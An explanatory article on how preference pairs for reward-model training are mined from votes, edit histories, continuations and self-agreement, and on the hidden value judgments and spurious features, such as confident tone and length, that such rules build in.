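# Hidden value judgments in preference pairs mined from unlabelled text

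## How preference pairs are made without asking anyone to judge

After its first training, a language model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions well. Developers therefore train it further on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better (the chosen response) and one marked as worse (the rejected response). In *Lecture 2* of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The chosen response names Rayleigh scattering and adds that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected response mentions only "the atmosphere and stuff" and basic physics.

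Usually a paid annotator supplies the mark by reading both responses and picking one. Sometimes the annotator uses a scale with several degrees of preference, which developers then mostly reduce to a plain choice. The mark is relative. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that both responses may be wrong, in which case "chosen" means only the less wrong one.

Developers can also make preference pairs without asking anyone to compare texts for training. Text on the internet often comes with a record of readers' votes, editors' changes and reversals, and the order of messages. A developer can write a rule that uses this record to pick the preferred text in each pair, for instance the answer with more votes, and apply it to millions of texts. The trained model's preferences then depend on what the rule selects for, which may be quality but may also be the taste of one website's users.

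### How a model learns from a pair

A reward model is a language model whose last layer developers have replaced, so that it gives a prompt and response a single number, the score. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about paired comparisons that dates from 1952: the chance of preferring one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Write c for the score of the chosen response and r for the score of the rejected one. Then

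P(chosen preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r − c))

and the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of this probability:

L = log(1 + e^(r − c))

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Rayleigh answer 1.2 and the vague answer 0.2. The difference is 1, so the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Each pair pushes on the scores in proportion to the probability the model gives to the wrong order, so the swapped pair pushes almost three times as hard (0.73 against 0.27). Adding 100 to both scores would leave the loss unchanged, so a single score means little on its own. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) add in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that this arbitrary shift can differ from one prompt to the next.

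The formula contains two scores and an order but no term for where the order came from, so training treats a pair that a physicist ranked after ten minutes' thought the same as one that a vote counter ranked. The choice of pairs can matter a good deal even when the usual tests don't show it. Li and colleagues trained two reward models for image captions on separate halves of one collection of pairs. The models reached similar accuracy on a standard benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucination, meaning claims that the image does not support.

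### How the scores steer a model

The policy is the language model that developers train or steer with the scores. The simplest way to steer it is best-of-N, which doesn't change the model itself. Developers draw N responses to a prompt, score them, and keep the one with the highest score. In an example from Lambert's lecture, four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so best-of-4 returns the first.

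Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant in which the trainer takes a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides by the standard deviation. The four scores above become roughly +1.4, −0.7, +0.4 and −1.2. Training then makes the responses with positive values more likely and the others less likely. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting too far from a reference model, and a coefficient sets how heavily drift counts against gains in score. Other methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the policy directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

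### Anthropic's pairs of 2021

A mining rule uses the structure or history of texts to pick which one is labelled "chosen", without asking anyone to compare them for training. Each rule depends on a linking assumption that the feature it uses (votes, survival, order or agreement) tracks how good a text is.

An early large example is *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers wanted reward models that would need fewer expensive human comparisons, so they added a stage between ordinary language training and training on those comparisons. They built the pairs for this stage from three public archives.

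Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied the most training pairs, 5.8 million. The team scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added 1 if the asker had accepted it. Answers with a negative vote count got −1. The team then drew two answers with different scores from each question that had them.

The formula contains several decisions. An answer with no upvotes scores 0 and an answer with one upvote scores 1, so one reader's vote can decide which answer is preferred. Answers with 100 and 120 upvotes both score 7, so they never form a pair. An accepted answer with 3 upvotes ties with an unaccepted answer that has 7 and beats an unaccepted answer that has 4. The asker's acceptance therefore counts about as much as doubling the votes. Someone who thinks the asker knows best whether the problem went away would give acceptance more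 weight, while someone who thinks the asker is poorly placed to judge, having needed to ask, would give it less.

For Reddit, the discussion site, the team paired comment threads under the same post that differed only in their last comment, and marked the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as better. This gave 1.1 million pairs. They excluded deleted comments and comments from bots. They also chose whose votes would count, by using only a hand-picked list of communities that they believed had the best data. The list includes AskHistorians and askscience, and also Showerthoughts, GetMotivated and malefashionadvice.

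Wikipedia keeps the full edit history of every page. Askell and colleagues looked for changes that an editor had undone, giving "suspected vandalism" as the reason. They paired the edited sections from before and after each reversal and marked the restored text as better, which produced 1.4 million pairs. The restored wording is normally the older one, so the rule favours text that survived editing over text that is merely newer.

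The three archives together supplied 8.3 million pairs, about 70 per cent of them from Stack Exchange. The team also turned each ranked pair into two new comparisons by placing the label GOOD or BAD in front of each text. In one, the better text labelled GOOD is preferred to the same text labelled BAD. In the other, the worse text labelled BAD is preferred to the same text labelled GOOD. In a side experiment on Reddit data, they kept the better human comment and replaced the worse one with a comment written by a language model, so authorship determined which comment was preferred. The extra stage reduced the number of human comparisons that later training needed.

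### Four families of rules

Developers have since mined other structures. Four families cover most of what they read.

| Rule | What it reads | Which text is chosen | Linking assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Upvotes, net votes or acceptance on a forum | The response with the higher count | Readers give more votes to better texts |
| Edits and drafts | The order of versions, and which version remained | The revised, restored or undamaged version | Revision improves a text, and bad changes do not last |
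| What came next | Position in a document or conversation | The passage that really followed the prompt | What a writer put next fits better than text from elsewhere |
| Self-agreement | How often a model reaches the same answer over many attempts | A response with the most frequent answer | A model's mistakes scatter, while its correct answers coincide |

Vote rules are still used, now at a larger scale. Wang and colleagues mined about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, and *PrefPalette* (2025) mined about 6.8 million from Reddit.

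The rule that prefers the text that actually came next needs no human readers. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cuts mathematical web text into openings and continuations. For each opening, it labels the true continuation as chosen and every other continuation in the same training batch as rejected. A batch of 32 passages therefore yields 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons.

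Some methods generate their own edits instead of using an existing edit history. Li and colleagues took captions from the web and used a program to damage them, for example by changing the red fence beside two brown horses to a blue one. The original caption is chosen and the damaged copy is rejected. These pairs resemble those from Wikipedia vandalism, but have the advantage that both texts share an author, a style and (mostly) a length. Self-agreement uses no outside text. If a model attempts a sum twenty times and twelve attempts end in the same number, one of those twelve becomes the chosen response and an attempt with a rarer result becomes the rejected one.

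### Value judgments, noise and error

Any of these rules will sometimes prefer the wrong text, for several different reasons. One is that the ranking is a value judgment, meaning that a well-informed person with different aims could reasonably reject it. For example, a programming question might have two sound answers, one that gives a single line of code to paste in and one that explains why the bug arose. If the single line has more votes, a rule based on votes chooses it. Someone with a broken website would agree with that ranking, but a student might not, even though both understand the answers.

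Random noise and factual error both differ from value judgments. If the single line leads by four votes to three because few people visited the page, another week's visitors might have reversed the order. More votes would settle the question, and over millions of pairs such accidents largely cancel. If the pasted line deletes the wrong files, the error is factual, and people would reject the ranking once they knew, whatever their aims.

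Research on human annotators makes similar distinctions. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, separates systematic from random variation because only systematic variation gives a model a pattern to learn. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) separates mistakes, such as a misclick or a misread instruction, from legitimate differences of view. But systematic variation doesn't always reflect a value judgment. A popular misconception can collect votes year after year, and a reward model will learn it as readily as a preference for short answers. Identifying a value judgment in mined data therefore requires checking both whether the ranking would recur with new readers and whether people who knew all the facts could still disagree about it.

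A harder problem is that people can use the same word for different standards. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. They treat the resulting disagreement as a measurement fault and propose asking a better question. That makes sense for a survey, but it isn't possible for mined pairs, because nobody asked the voters or editors a question. A rule based on vote counts or edits therefore captures some mixture of those meanings, and the developer may never learn what the mixture is.

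### Cases near the boundary

A rule that builds preference pairs from upvotes relies on human judgments, but nobody was asked to compare the two answers. An upvoter reacts to one answer, for reasons that may include gratitude or amusement, and the rule later pairs it with another that the upvoter may never have read. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, call such judgments "found" rather than "elicited". Their collection holds 317 million of them on 2.8 million texts. Besides votes, it includes gatekeepers' decisions, such as whether a journal or conference accepted a paper, and selections by editors and prize juries. Written criteria captured least of the shared preference where the labels came from community votes, so a developer who mines votes is relying on a standard that is unusually hard to write down.

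*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) told its annotators to follow their own opinion and added, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." Readers can dispute that instruction, and researchers can change it and collect the data again. Upvoters, by contrast, get no instructions about training. Neither does the Wikipedia editor who writes "suspected vandalism". The editor makes a real judgment, but for the sake of the encyclopedia, so the rule that reuses it counts as mining.

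Clicks on the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply don't belong in this category, because a user who clicks it is giving an explicit verdict on the reply, even with little thought. Verdicts from a language model acting as judge don't belong either, because a developer has asked the model which of two responses is better, usually under written criteria that anyone can inspect. Self-agreement is a close case, but it does belong, because the model only answers the original question many times and a program counts the answers.

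Automatic checks of correctness are also a separate case. When a mathematics problem has a known solution, a program can choose a right response over a wrong one by checking the content, without inferring worth from a history. Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, used simple functions that label a pair by surface features, for example by preferring the longer or the more positive text. These functions don't use a history either, and the team chose them by studying pairs that already had labels. They did poorly on one large human-labelled dataset, where length agreed with the annotators 52 per cent of the time. The best function, a list of offensive words, reached 60 per cent, but only on the 1.3 per cent of pairs it could label. On a smaller dataset, length agreed about 70 per cent of the time. A rule such as "longer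 is better" is at least visible in the code, where anyone can object to it.

### Why developers want mined pairs

Cost is the most obvious reason to make pairs without human judges. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and thinks developers probably spend millions on data that never reaches a final model. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* used 3,603 annotators in five countries, at vendor rates of $28 to $90 an hour. By contrast, Li and colleagues built 22,000 caption pairs in ten seconds on one processor core. Teams without a large budget have few other ways to get pairs that do not depend on somebody else's model.

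Mined pairs cost little to make, so datasets of them can be large. Askell and colleagues reported mined datasets of millions of pairs and final-stage datasets of thousands or tens of thousands. But most mined pairs contain text that people wrote, and Lambert reports that preference training works best on responses from the model being trained or a closely related one. For this reason, developers have often trained on mined pairs first and human comparisons afterwards.

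The last motive is that annotators disagree. Fan and colleagues cite subjective, inconsistent and mistaken labels as a reason to do without them, and Li and colleagues count disagreement among the drawbacks of annotation. Xu and colleagues, however, report an analysis of two preference datasets in which over 30 per cent of the examples showed disagreement, and plain error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Most of the disagreement was therefore of the kind that value judgments produce, and a mining rule does not resolve it, which weakens the argument. On a forum that ranks answers by upvotes minus downvotes, an answer with 50 up and 40 down ranks the same as one with 10 up and none down. If the first answer becomes the chosen text in a pair, the pair does not record the 40 downvotes.

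## Why a rule about structure is also a claim about what is good

Developers who mine preference pairs hope that the reward model will learn which texts are good, and will still recognise good texts away from the site that supplied the pairs. The argument for expecting this runs as follows:

1. In each pair, the mining rule marks one text as chosen and the other as rejected.
2. The process behind the mark (voting, editing, writing on) tends to favour better texts.
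3. All other differences between chosen and rejected texts average out over many pairs.
4. So a reward model that trains on the pairs learns quality.

Fan and colleagues draw the hopeful conclusion from their experiments that much of the supervision developers credit to human preferences may already be latent in ordinary text. They add that there are new questions about how such signals fail.

The rule marks one text in each pair, which is hard to dispute because it is what the program does. But marking one commits the developer to ranking the two texts in every pair the rule forms, because a pair cannot record that they are equally good, or good in such different ways that neither is better.

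The linking assumption is that the process favours better texts, and it can be useful even if the tendency is quite weak. Suppose the better text is the chosen one in 51 per cent of a million pairs. Then 510,000 pairs are in the right order, 10,000 more than an even split would give. That excess is twenty times the standard deviation expected from chance, so the reward model has a real signal to learn from. This is why scale is so attractive. But the same arithmetic applies to any other feature. If the longer text is the chosen one in 51 per cent of pairs, the signal for length is just as clear, and at 60 per cent it is far clearer.

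The linking assumption also depends on what "better" means, and people disagree about that as they do about "helpful". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, examined people's open-ended accounts of their preferences and found that people define even truthfulness in varying and conflicting ways, although they generally seem to agree on it. Votes on a given site could therefore track truthfulness under one definition but not another.

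The argument therefore depends mostly on the idea that other differences average out. Only accidental differences do, and a mathematical result shows what happens to systematic ones.

### What the loss rewards

Li and colleagues worked out the best possible scores for an idealised case. Suppose that chosen texts come from one distribution and rejected texts from another, and that the two sides of a pair are independent draws. Write P(a) for the probability of a text a among the chosen texts, and Q(a) for its probability among the rejected ones. (If the texts answer a prompt, both probabilities are for that prompt.)

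Now take two texts, a and b. They can meet in training with a as chosen and b as rejected, which has probability P(a)Q(b), or the other way round, which has probability P(b)Q(a). The Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the model's predicted chance of preferring a equals the share of these meetings in which a was the chosen text:

P(a)Q(b) / [P(a)Q(b) + P(b)Q(a)]

Solving for the difference between the scores gives

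s(a) − s(b) = log[P(a)/Q(a)] − log[P(b)/Q(b)]

and one formula satisfies this for every pair of texts at once:

s(a) = log[P(a)/Q(a)] + constant

The best score for a text is the logarithm of how much more common it is among chosen texts than among rejected ones. The formula has no separate term for quality, so texts with bullet points score high if they are more common among the chosen texts, just as correct texts do.

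The formula also shows that a collection of good texts is not enough, because what the reward model learns about correctness depends on which texts the rule rejects. Li and colleagues describe a simplified case in which a fixed share of the texts on every topic, say 90 per cent, is correct. If the rejected texts come from other prompts, 90 per cent of them are correct too, so the two figures cancel and the best score measures only whether a text is on the right topic. Another rule starts from the same texts and chooses the same ones, but rejects a copy of each with its correctness switched. The correct version of a text then scores higher than the incorrect one by log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, even though one original in ten was wrong.

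### A worked example

Imagine a mining rule that does favour correct answers. Correct answers make up 60 per cent of the chosen texts and 50 per cent of the rejected ones. The rule also favours a confident tone, which occurs in 70 per cent of chosen texts and 40 per cent of rejected ones. Within each side, tone and correctness are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

| Answer | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | Ratio | Score (log of ratio) |
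|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 0.42 | 0.20 | 2.1 | 0.74 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.28 | 0.20 | 1.4 | 0.34 |
| Correct and hesitant | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| Wrong and hesitant | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.4 | −0.92 |

Being correct multiplies the ratio by 1.5, which adds log 1.5 = 0.41 to the score. A confident tone multiplies the ratio by 3.5, which adds log 3.5 = 1.25. A confident wrong answer therefore scores 0.85 more than a hesitant correct one, and under the Bradley–Terry formula the wrong answer wins with probability 0.70.

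The reward model has learned accurately from its training pairs. Out of every 1,000 pairs, 84 rank a confident wrong answer above a hesitant correct one and 36 do the reverse, so the confident wrong answer is preferred in 70 per cent of these cases. Ten times as much data would not change that share. The linking assumption also holds, since the rule picks the correct answer 60 per cent of the time when two answers differ in correctness. For correctness to weigh as much as tone, that figure would have to be about 78 per cent.

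Using the 1.25 weight to rank the confident answer higher is a value judgment when both answers are correct, because some readers want a plain answer and others want to see the doubts. The same weight produces a factual error when the confident answer is wrong. A developer who removes only the pairs with these errors may leave much of the preference for confidence in place.

Checking averages can miss such a preference. Li and colleagues give an example where half the chosen texts are short and half are long, and the same is true of the rejected texts, so length looks balanced. Suppose the texts are definitions and tutorials. Short definitions make up 40 per cent of the chosen texts and 10 per cent of the rejected ones, and long definitions the reverse. Tutorials follow the opposite pattern. The ratio of chosen to rejected share is then 4 for short definitions and 1/4 for long ones. Length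 stops mattering only if it is balanced within each kind of content.

### Where the result stops

The formula describes a reward model that can give any text any score, but a real one computes its score from a limited set of features. Li and colleagues' scorer is a small layer on top of a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images), and they froze that model's weights. They proved that, under a fixed penalty on large weights, the layer's direction depends on a weighted average of the differences between chosen and rejected texts, with more weight on pairs the scorer still tends to get wrong. Systematic differences still drive the scores, but their weights are no longer exactly those in the worked example.

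Their results on length show how far practice can depart from the formula. About two thirds of the damaged captions are exactly as long as the originals, and across the whole set, rejected captions are about 5 per cent shorter. Yet on a part of one benchmark where length matters, longer responses tended to score lower with a 2-billion-parameter model (a correlation of −0.57) and higher with an 8-billion-parameter model (+0.44), although the pairs were constructed in the same way. Nearly balancing length in the pairs did not make the scores independent of it, and nobody could have predicted the direction of the relationship from the pairs.

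The result also requires that any text that can occur among the chosen texts can occur among the rejected ones, and vice versa. If some feature appears only in chosen texts, the ratio is infinite and nothing in the loss limits how far apart the scores can get. Li and colleagues' data break this condition, because some of their rejected captions belong to a different image and could never be the true caption.

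For mining, the most important condition is that the preferred and rejected texts are independent. The rule that prefers the text that really came next nearly meets this condition, because the rejected continuations are the true continuations of other passages. A damaged copy doesn't meet it, because the copy depends on its original. Li and colleagues illustrate the effect with two possible responses, one of which makes up 80 per cent of the originals, and an edit that always swaps them. Independent comparisons would put the scores log 16 apart. When one comparison in eight sets an original against its own edited copy, as in their training, the gap shrinks to log 11.

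The proof also doesn't cover pairs in which a judge picked the winner, or vote pairs, where the choice similarly depends on comparing the two answers. For these pairs, the frequencies on each side aren't enough to determine the scores, which depend on how often each text beats each of the others. A feature associated with winning still gets a higher score, but a developer would have to work out its weight from the pairs themselves. The result also assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a finite dataset or how a policy will behave.

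### Two experiments on the choice of pairs

The two caption scorers that differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucination came from pairs that Li and colleagues had sorted with CLIP, an older model that measures how well a caption fits an image. The team ranked the pairs by how far CLIP's measure fell between the original and the damaged copy. Then they trained one scorer on the quarter of pairs where the fall was largest and another on the quarter where CLIP noticed nothing, about 15,000 pairs each. (Their abstract speaks of disjoint halves, but the experiment used the two extreme quarters.)

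On the development benchmark, the two scorers were nearly level, at 59.7 and 60.3 per cent. On a second benchmark, one scored 72.0 at judging hallucination and 63.4 at judging reasoning, while the other scored 78.4 and 56.8. The hallucination gap is about 48 of 749 test pairs. The reasoning gap is only about 21 of 317, so it could more easily be luck. In a similar pair of scorers on a 4-billion-parameter model, the one trained on the edits CLIP could detect scored 4.4 points higher on hallucination.

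The split was partly an accident of CLIP's design. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a caption, and these captions average 150 words. In 43 per cent of pairs the edit came too late for CLIP to detect, and the "unnoticed" quarter came from those pairs. So the two scorers may differ partly because one was given edits near the start of captions and the other was given edits further on. That difference could change which errors a reward model catches, though few developers would think of it as a decision about values.

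Changing the loss, the order of the pairs, the number of steps or the amount of data had much less effect, moving the development benchmark by at most 1.4 points. A developer who watches only that benchmark could conclude that nothing in the training matters much, and would miss the difference between the two scorers.

In the other experiment, the team used captions written by people as the chosen texts and captions written by a language model for the same images as the rejected ones. The resulting scorer got 36 per cent on the development benchmark, where guessing would get 50, although the rule seems reasonable if people describe images better than models do. In four separate tests, the scorer also picked one of sixteen model-written captions for each image. Its picks mentioned an object that was not in the image 41 to 43 per cent of the time, against 37 to 41 per cent for random picks,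 and it did worse than random in all four tests.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that the scorer had learned to tell human authors from models. Models wrote both responses in each benchmark pair, and the response that looked more human tended to be the worse one. In a control that supports this explanation, the scorer trained on pairs in which the chosen text was a model's caption and the rejected text was a damaged copy of it. It reached 69 per cent, as good as a scorer trained on human captions and their damaged copies. Model-written text did no harm as long as both texts in a pair had the same author. Askell and colleagues used pairs with the same confound in a side experiment, where people's Reddit comments were the preferred texts and a model's comments were the rejected ones.

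### Who chose, from what, and for what purpose

The log-ratio result shows what a reward model learns from pairs, but not what people meant by the behaviour behind them. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) offer a general way to interpret such behaviour. They propose that almost anything a person does around a robot reveals something about what the person wants, if one knows what else the person could have done.

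Their framework has two ingredients. One is the set of options from which the person chose, which may be explicit or merely implied. The other is a "grounding", which translates each option into something that the robot could do, so that it can have a reward. The person then chooses an option with a probability that rises with its reward:

P(choice) = e^(β × reward of the choice) / sum over all options of e^(β × reward of the option)

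β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The choice is random when β is zero, and the person almost always picks the best option when β is very large. With two options and β equal to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

The clearest example is switching a robot off. If a person presses the button, the robot stays where it is, and if they do nothing, it carries on. Pressing the button therefore ranks staying put above carrying on, but not above options that weren't available. The example closest to a mining rule involves a carpet. If a room has a paved path and a spotless carpet, people have probably avoided walking on the carpet, and a robot can infer that it should too. Wikipedia's surviving sentences are similar evidence, because they also show how earlier people left things.

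For mined pairs, the framework suggests asking of each rule who chose, from what, and for what purpose.

| Rule | Who chose | From what | For what purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Readers who opened the page and could vote | Voting up, voting down or doing nothing, for each text they read | To thank, to agree, to reward effort or a joke |
| Edits and drafts | An editor or the author | Leaving the text alone, restoring an old version or rewriting it | To improve that page or document |
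| What came next | The writer | Anything the writer could have put there | To continue that document |
| Self-agreement | Nobody | No options | None |

Nobody in any of these rows chose between the two texts as answers for a chatbot's user. Vote totals, for example, also depend on how many readers see each answer. Suppose 1,000 readers see one answers and 100 see another that was posted a day later, and one reader in twenty votes for whichever answer they see. The totals are 50 and 5, so a rule that compares totals marks the earlier answer as better. If we instead treat each reader as choosing between voting and moving on, the same record shows that readers liked the two answers equally.

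A document's real continuation was, at best, what the writer preferred among everything they could have written, and a passage from someone else's document was hardly a serious candidate. Comparing the two mostly tests whether a text fits its opening, which is a small part of what the writer was deciding. For captions that a program damages, the developer is the chooser and decides which errors count by listing the edits. Self-agreement has no chooser, so the framework doesn't apply to it, and that rule can rest only on a statistical claim about how a model's errors are distributed.

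Jeon and colleagues warn that an implied set of options is risky because nobody observes it and the designer may get it wrong. A robot with a wrong model of the person could end up with a worse reward than one a designer wrote by hand. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studied cases where a robot assumes different options from those the person really had, and found that some of these errors are very damaging while others do no harm on average. So a wrong set of options is a reason to check a mining rule, but doesn't by itself show that the rule fails.

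The formula also assumes that people tend to choose what they want. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that people depart from this in systematic ways, for instance when the framing of a choice affects their decision. They also cite a proof that behaviour, even combined with a bias towards simple explanations, can't rule out the absurd theory that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences. Some assumption about how people decide therefore has to come from outside the data. They recommend one that attributes errors to limited time and effort and gives more weight to decisions made after longer thought, but vote totals don't record how long people thought.

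### The case for using behaviour anyway

Defenders of mining can reply that paid judgment has the same faults. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people first stated how much seven qualities of an AI response mattered to them, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. They said helpfulness and factual accuracy mattered most, at about 90 and 89 out of 100. But among responses to the same prompt, features the survey hadn't mentioned, such as length, formatting and the language of refusal, were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as the text measures designed to match the seven qualities. The paper also summarises earlier findings that raters overestimate how factual assertive responses are and prefer responses that agree with them. The confident wrong answer in the worked example could just as easily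 have come from a dataset of paid comparisons.

The same study still gives some reasons to ask people what they want. Participants who cared more about a quality did favour responses from models that other participants saw as strong in it, so part of the gap comes from crude measures of the text. When participants explicitly said they wanted shorter answers, length had less weight in their ratings. Such statements help to interpret the ratings, but the voters behind an archive have left none.

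Another argument for using behaviour is that votes on a large forum can come from far more people than any annotation budget could pay for. Those people often know the subject and had a real use for the answer, whereas a few annotators working to a company's instructions can impose their own narrow taste. But a large group isn't necessarily representative. The dataset Chen and colleagues used has fewer than 1,400 raters, but its makers recruited for diversity, and the raters were born in 75 countries. A programming forum has many more voters, nearly all of whom came because they program.

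Benchmark results also support training on behaviour. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on the feedback that users give in real conversations with chatbots, without annotated pairs, and these models matched or beat conventional ones. Li and colleagues found that a small scoring layer did 3 to 4 points better on their development benchmark when trained on 15,000 of their mined pairs, which used damaged captions, than on 15,000 curated pairs. This is weaker evidence for mining than it appears, because the mined captions were longer and so contained more than twice as much text. The curated pairs also came from a dataset built on AI feedback, so the result doesn't compare mining with human judgment. When the team trained the whole model, the curated pairs did better in the categories where length matters little.

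These results show that mined pairs can teach something useful. They do less to rule out unstated values in those pairs, since two scorers with the same benchmark score can reward different things. Scale doesn't settle the matter either, although Wang and colleagues found signs that larger reward models rely less on style. The defence does establish that mined pairs should be compared with the alternative, which is pairs labelled by people with their own habits and a set of instructions. A developer has to ask which of the two biases is easier to see and correct.

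### The dispute over revealed preference

This issue goes back to an older debate in economics over revealed preference theory, which holds that an observer can derive what people prefer from what they choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if people's preferences are complete and consistent in certain ways, a single number for each option can represent them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that developers rely on revealed preference theory when they train on preferences as a substitute for values. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* that essentially none of the theorem's conditions are met when developers train on human feedback, because preferences drift, depend on context and have many dimensions.

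Lambert traces two of the objections to economists. Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that a choice is not the same as a preference, and Albert Hirschman added in 1984 that people have preferences about their preferences. For example, a reader may upvote a cruel joke but wish the site had fewer of them. The upvote shows only that the reader found the joke funny, but a mining rule would count it as a reason to produce more cruel jokes.

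Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take the criticism further by pointing out that a preference, in the mathematics, is only an ordering of two options. It might stand for a tendency to choose, a liking, or a considered judgment, and it leaves out the reasons. People build their preferences from reasons and from richer ideas such as helpfulness or honesty, so someone who knows only the ordering can't tell how it should extend to new cases. For example, readers could produce the same pair by preferring a one-line fix for different reasons. If they prefer it because the site is for people with urgent problems, the preference shouldn't carry over to a student's question, but if they prefer it because it is easier to check, perhaps it should.

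A choice doesn't always reveal a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must either stay in a democracy and risk poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. Each option may be good and bad in such different ways that neither is better and they aren't equal either, but people still choose in such situations. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) uses the example of a traveller who picks Lisbon over Barcelona to make the point that an AI system trained on this behaviour can't distinguish a real preference from a choice the traveller had to make without one. Two good answers to a question about leaving a job or caring for a parent may be incomparable in the same way, and a mining rule will rank them anyway. The same paper concedes that developers will probably keep using preferences because behavioural data are so abundant.

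Other critics object to treating preferences as fixed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes standard training as optimising against a snapshot that stays the same after collection while people and the world change. In an archive, the snapshot can be old, since a vote from ten years ago counts as much as one from last week. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interaction. On a forum, that would mean readers learned what a good answer looks like partly from years of seeing a certain kind of answer at the top of the page.

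Preference data can be useful even if these critics are right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score for narrow tasks, such as mathematics homework, where people are usually willing to trade correctness against length and can say how. They also suggest a more modest reading of the labels, in which annotators who answer a question such as "How well do these responses follow the instructions?" are judging how good a response is for the kind of thing it is. A reward model that learns from these judgments is a reasonable guide within that setting but a doubtful one outside it.

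Mined pairs also rank texts as examples of a particular kind of writing. Annotators' instructions specify the kind, but in an archive it depends on where the judgment was made. A voter judges a text as an answer on that site, and an editor who reverses a change judges it as a passage in an encyclopedia. The mining rule records which text was preferred but not what it was being judged as. A developer who trains a general assistant on Wikipedia's reversals is therefore assuming, without support from the edit history, that what makes a good encyclopedia sentence also makes a good reply to someone who asks for a birthday toast.

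## When the text with more votes is taken as better

The linking assumption behind vote rules is that readers give more votes to better texts. It requires, at a minimum, that readers see both answers, judge them on merit, and vote without following the existing votes. Researchers have tested all three conditions on real sites, and each fails to some extent. Reward models trained on votes still do well on many tests, so vote counts must contain a good deal of information about quality.

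### What 15 million pairs taught

The best evidence for votes is WorldPM, a set of reward models that Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team trained on Stack Exchange. They draw two answers to a question at random and label the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as better. The asker's acceptance counts as one extra upvote. In Askell and colleagues' formula, acceptance was worth about as much as doubling the votes, so the asker's opinion matters far less in WorldPM when a question is popular.

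Before settling on Stack Exchange, the team took 800,000 pairs from each of three sites and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each set. The table gives the percentage of test pairs each model ranked correctly. Guessing would get 50. Chatbot Arena is a site where visitors compare two chatbots' replies, and RewardBench is a mixed test of chat, reasoning and safety.

| Source of the pairs | Choices of Chatbot Arena visitors | Questions with a known answer | RewardBench |
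|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |

The same rule produced very different reward models. The model trained on Reddit's pairs was slightly better than the one trained on Quora's at recognising correct answers, but clearly worse at predicting what Chatbot Arena visitors like. Some of Stack Exchange's lead may be due to its moderators rather than its voters. Wang and colleagues point to the site's stricter quality control and suspect that moderators remove replies with little substance. If so, votes from the same people would be a poorer guide to quality on a loosely moderated site.

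The main experiment used about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On adversarial tests, where one response contains a planted error or goes off topic, models of every size improved steadily as the number of pairs grew. On the six objective tests, where only one response is correct, the smallest model didn't improve at all. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly at simple programming and at following instructions, but got worse on harder tests. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. Votes therefore contain information about correctness, but only a large model trained on many pairs seems able to learn much of it.

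More pairs didn't help a model of any size on subjective tests, where a reward model has to predict the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors, trained annotators, or GPT-4 acting as a judge. Wang and colleagues mainly blame style. When they adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did beat the 7-billion one, except where GPT-4 was the judge, but extra pairs still brought no improvement. They leave the reason open, but suspect that Stack Exchange's voters and the people behind the tests have somewhat different preferences.

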